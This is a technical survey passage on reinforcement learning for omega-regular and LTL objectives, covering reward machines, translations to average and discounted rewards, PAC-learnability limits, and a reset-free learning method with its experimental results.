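Some reward machines take only labels such as "at the dock" as input, so a designer can use the same machine in many environments. Alur and colleagues proved that, for the objective "see b infinitely often", no such machine works in every environment when the learner maximizes its long-run average reward. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for each b. A policy with a 0.9 chance of seeing b at every step and a 0.1 chance of never seeing it has an expected average of 0.9. A policy that always sees b once every hundred steps averages only 0.01, although it is better because it is certain to meet the objective.

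Giving rewards between the b's as well would not help. During a long enough gap, a finite machine must repeat a cycle of its states, and it then gives the same rewards as it would if no b ever came again. As the b's become rarer, the average reward approaches that of a run without any b's.

### Translating an automaton into an average reward

Le and colleagues proved that long-run average rewards can represent every omega-regular objective if the reward machine reads the actual states and actions. In a simpler version of their construction, the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities.

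We start with the product of the environment and a deterministic automaton for the objective. As before, success depends on which end component the run settles in. But if we give a reward of 1 for every step in any end component that contains what the automaton requires, a learner can collect full reward and still fail the objective. Suppose a robot has to visit the right-hand of two rooms infinitely often, and can stay in the left-hand room or cross over. The two rooms together form such a component, so the robot would get 1 at every step even if it stayed on the left forever.

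To prevent this, Le and colleagues shrink each accepting component until each state has only one action left. Whenever a state has two actions, they keep one that begins a path to an accepting state, delete the other, and drop any states the agent can no longer reach. In each of the two rooms, the only action left is to cross to the other.

We then list enough of these small components to cover every state that belongs to one. In each covered state, the prescribed action comes from the first component on the list that contains that state. The agent gets 1 for every step in a covered state until it takes an action that isn't prescribed there, and 0 forever after that.

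A run can average 1 only if the agent eventually follows the prescriptions of a single component forever. The agent then visits every state of that component infinitely often with probability 1, so the run succeeds. Conversely, an agent that maximizes the probability of success can keep its original strategy until it first reaches a covered state, and follow the prescriptions from then on. The highest expected average therefore equals the highest probability of success.

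This reward makes the right policies optimal, but it doesn't rank the others correctly. A robot that stays in the left room for one step and then crosses over forever meets the objective, yet its average reward is 0.

### When the possible transitions are unknown

The full construction doesn't require the designer to know which transitions are possible. The machine's state also contains the set of transitions that have occurred so far, and the machine determines the components and prescriptions from this set. If the agent departs from a prescription by a transition already in the set, its rewards stop. They can start again when a new transition occurs, because it may change the components.

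There are only finitely many transitions, so the set eventually stops growing. If the agent then gets a reward of 1 at every step, it is following a component that is closed under the observed transitions. It takes each of the component's actions infinitely often, so with probability 1 every possible outcome of these actions has already occurred. The component is therefore closed in the real environment too.

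At the junction, a robot that keeps taking road B gets a reward of 0 as long as it always comes straight back. Once it has passed the checkpoint and returned, the observed transitions show that a robot that always takes road B will pass the checkpoint again and again, so it gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Road B's average reward is therefore 1 if the road can lead past the checkpoint, even if it does so only once in a million trips, and 0 if it can't.

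The result is consistent with the theorem of Alur and colleagues, which concerns a fixed machine that reads only labels. Le and colleagues build a different machine for each set of states and actions, which settles a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. The machine can be very large, since a product with only 20 transitions has more than a million possible sets of observed transitions. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

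### Discounted rewards for accepting transitions

Most earlier methods used discounted rewards. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Sadigh and colleagues were probably the first to propose linear temporal logic (LTL) as an objective for learners that don't build a model of their environment. Their 2014 method translated LTL formulas into Rabin automata that produced rewards, but Hahn and colleagues found in 2019 that the translation was wrong in some cases.

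Hahn and colleagues used limit-deterministic Büchi automata instead. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if accepting transitions occur infinitely often. A deterministic one can't recognise objectives such as "see b only finitely often", but a limit-deterministic one can, because it can switch nondeterministically to a state where every step without a b is an accepting transition and any b makes the automaton reject. The switch amounts to a guess that no more b's will come. In the product, it becomes an extra action for the agent.

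The simplest method gives a fixed reward for each accepting transition. As with a reward of 1 for each b, this can favour a policy that probably accepts often over one that certainly accepts, but rarely. Hahn and colleagues avoid this by adding a target state. After each accepting transition, the process moves to the target with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent maximises its probability of reaching the target. If accepting transitions occur infinitely often, this probability is 1, however rare they are. If only k occur, it is 1 − ζᵏ, which is small when ζ is close to 1. A learner can approximate this probability with a discounted reward for reaching the target.

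In 2020 Bozkurt and colleagues proposed a method with two discount factors. Accepting steps have a reward of 1 − γ₁ and the discount factor γ₁, while all other steps have no reward and a larger discount factor γ₂ < 1. If γ₂ were 1, k accepting steps would be worth

(1 − γ₁)(1 + γ₁ + … + γ₁ᵏ⁻¹) = 1 − γ₁ᵏ,

the same expression as in the target-state method. With γ₂ < 1, long waits between accepting steps lower the total, so γ₂ has to be much closer to 1 than γ₁.

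How close to 1 these numbers must be depends on the environment. Suppose a robot has to dock infinitely often and can choose between two wings of a building. It gets into the first with probability 0.4, and can then dock forever. It always gets into the second, but after each docking it falls into a cellar with probability 0.01. Its probability of success is 0.4 in the first wing and 0 in the second. In the second wing it reaches the extra target with probability

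(1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.99ζ).

This is about 0.50 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.09 for ζ = 0.999, so the robot makes the right choice only if ζ is above about 0.993. Both methods have a threshold above which they give optimal policies in a given environment, but Alur and colleagues point out that the threshold depends on the unknown probabilities. Setting the parameters extremely close to 1 slows learning. When we solve for the values by repeated updates, the error is guaranteed to halve in about 69 rounds for γ = 0.99 and in about 693 for γ = 0.999.

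Alur and colleagues mention extensions of such reductions to stochastic games, where an opponent can exploit the guess. Suppose the opponent goes round a loop of a's and can leave it once, by a b-edge to another loop of a's. Every run has at most one b, so the agent always meets the objective "see b only finitely often". But in the product game, the opponent can wait for the agent to guess and then take the b-edge. If the agent never guesses, the opponent stays in the first loop. The automaton rejects in both cases. A deterministic parity automaton avoids this because it doesn't guess.

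### Why finitely many samples aren't enough

Le and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns optimal policies for average rewards in the limit. In round k it solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k to within 1/k, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Since there are only finitely many positional policies, from some round on every policy it returns is optimal for the average, though the learner can't detect when it has reached that round. Combined with the translation, the algorithm can learn every omega-regular objective in the limit.

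A stronger guarantee would be PAC (probably approximately correct) learning. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proved that they exist for an LTL objective only if the objective is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always decides whether a run succeeds.

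We can picture their argument as a robot in a room with two buttons. At each press, one button takes the robot to its dock with probability p, the other takes it to the cellar with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The robot doesn't know which button is which. Always pressing the right one succeeds with probability 1, and always pressing the wrong one fails with probability 1. Until something happens, the robot can only guess, and in N presses nothing happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. It follows that a learner needs at least

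N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is 161 presses if p = 0.01, 1,609 if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, no number of presses is enough for every environment.

The same argument works for every LTL objective that isn't finitary. Yang and colleagues show that each such objective has a run that repeats a pattern forever, but after any number of repetitions, some other continuation would reverse the result. The pattern replaces the presses where nothing happens, and the two exits lead to success and failure.

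Discounting avoids the problem by making the difference between the buttons unimportant. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.000001, a reward of 1 for docking makes the correct button worth only about 0.0001. A learner that picks the wrong button is therefore almost optimal for the discounted reward, although it succeeds with probability 0 instead of 1.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that safety objectives have no PAC algorithm. They also showed that no reduction from safety to discounted rewards can ensure that nearly optimal policies for the reward are nearly optimal for safety, at least when each step of the new process uses at most one step of the original. The translation by Le and colleagues does ensure this, but it produces an average-reward problem, and such problems have no PAC algorithm either.

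### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The designer can make the objective finitary, for example by requiring the robot to dock within 100 steps. Yang and colleagues show how to turn such an objective into a sum of rewards over finitely many steps, for which PAC algorithms exist.

If the objective can't be changed, the designer needs some information about the environment. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that requires a lower bound on the probabilities of all possible transitions. If that bound is 0.01 and the agent has tried an action 1,000 times in some state, the chance that it has missed a particular possible outcome is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The learner can therefore identify the possible transitions with high confidence. Other algorithms require information about how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.

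A third approach does not guarantee a good policy. Yang and colleagues describe an algorithm by Ashok and colleagues that runs for a given time and reports a bound on how far its policy is from the optimum. The bound may be 1, which gives the designer no information about how good the policy is.

Discounted logics change what the objective means. For example, "eventually dock" can mean docking before a random deadline that arrives with probability 0.01 at each step. A run that docks at step t then counts for 0.99ᵗ, so the shortcut from the beginning of this section scores higher under this objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* gives a general condition for learnability. Roughly, for any required accuracy, we must be able to compute a number n such that the first n steps of every run determine its payoff to that accuracy. Discounted sums satisfy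 this condition, but Büchi objectives don't, because they are prefix-independent.

### Learning without restarts

In 2021 Yang and colleagues tested the methods of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues on two tasks, one of which was the two-button problem. For that problem they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 in five steps, gave each method between 10 and 100,000 samples, and estimated how often it learned a policy within 0.1 of the optimum. For every p, this proportion came close to 100 per cent with enough samples, but the number of samples needed to reach 90 per cent rose steeply as p fell.

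These methods normally learn in episodes, and the environment returns to its starting state after each one. A robot in a real building may have no such reset. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025; journal version March 2026) presents a method that learns from a single uninterrupted run. It requires an environment where the agent can get from any state to any other, and an objective for which adding a finite number of steps to the start of a successful run never makes it fail. "Dock infinitely often" and "bump into furniture only finitely often" meet this condition, but "never drive onto the stairs" doesn't.

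Even if the agent can reach every part of the environment, the automaton may get stuck after a wrong guess. Kazemi and colleagues therefore let the agent reset the automaton, but not the environment. Each reset gives a negative reward c, each accepting transition gives 1, and all other steps give 0. In general, rewarding each accepting transition can favour a likely success over a certain one. That can't happen here because the agent can always return from wherever it is, so its best probability of success is either 0 or 1.

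The penalty has to be large enough to stop the agent from resetting forever. Suppose a robot has to dock infinitely often and bump into furniture only finitely often. A careful routine docks once every 100 steps, for an average reward of 0.01. A careless routine fits ten dockings, one bump and one reset into every 20 steps, for an average reward of (10 + c)/20. With c = −1 this is 0.45, which is higher than the careful routine's average. The careless routine earns less only if c is below −9.8. A suitable penalty therefore depends on the environment, as the discount factors do in the earlier methods.

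The agent learns by differential Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action and an estimate r̄ of the best long-run average. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it computes the error

d = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum runs over all actions b. It then adds αd to Q(s, a) and ηαd to r̄, where α and η control the speed of learning.

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones by Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. on ten tasks. The environments had between 4 and 2,592 states, and their products with the automata had up to 15,426. In the first experiment, no method could reset the environment. They drew 200 random combinations of settings for each method and task, and trained with each combination for 10 million steps. On many tasks, no combination worked for the earlier methods, while the new method succeeded with probability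 1 under at least some combinations on every task.

In the second experiment, the earlier methods could reset the environment, and the researchers tuned all methods by hand. The table gives learning times in seconds for six of the ten tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Task | States in the product | Kazemi and colleagues, no resets | Hahn and colleagues, with resets | Bozkurt and colleagues, with resets |
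|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| windyStoch | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Of the ten tasks, the new method was fastest on three and tied for fastest on one. On the other six, including the two with the largest products, it was slower than at least one other method. Its main advantage is therefore that it needs no resets. The researchers set the penalty to −1 on eight tasks, −2 on doublegrid and −150 on adverse.

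In a third experiment, the agent also had to maximise the average of an ordinary reward among the policies that meet the objective. As with the two loops where b must recur and the average must be exactly 1, this can require infinite memory. Kazemi and colleagues use a reward machine with two modes. In the first, the agent gets the ordinary reward, and at each step the machine switches with a small probability β to the second. There, all rewards are lower, and the machine switches back when an accepting transition occurs. If β is small enough and the penalties for resets are large enough, the best policy for this machine needs only finite memory and comes as close to the optimum as required. If β tends to 0 while the policy runs, the policy reaches the optimum, but its memory grows without limit.

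On all seven tasks in this experiment, the learned policies met the objective with probability 1. In one task, a two-state example that requires infinite memory, the average was 0.999 and the optimum is 1. The optimum on the other six is 0. The average was −0.1 on one of these and within 0.004 of the optimum on the rest.
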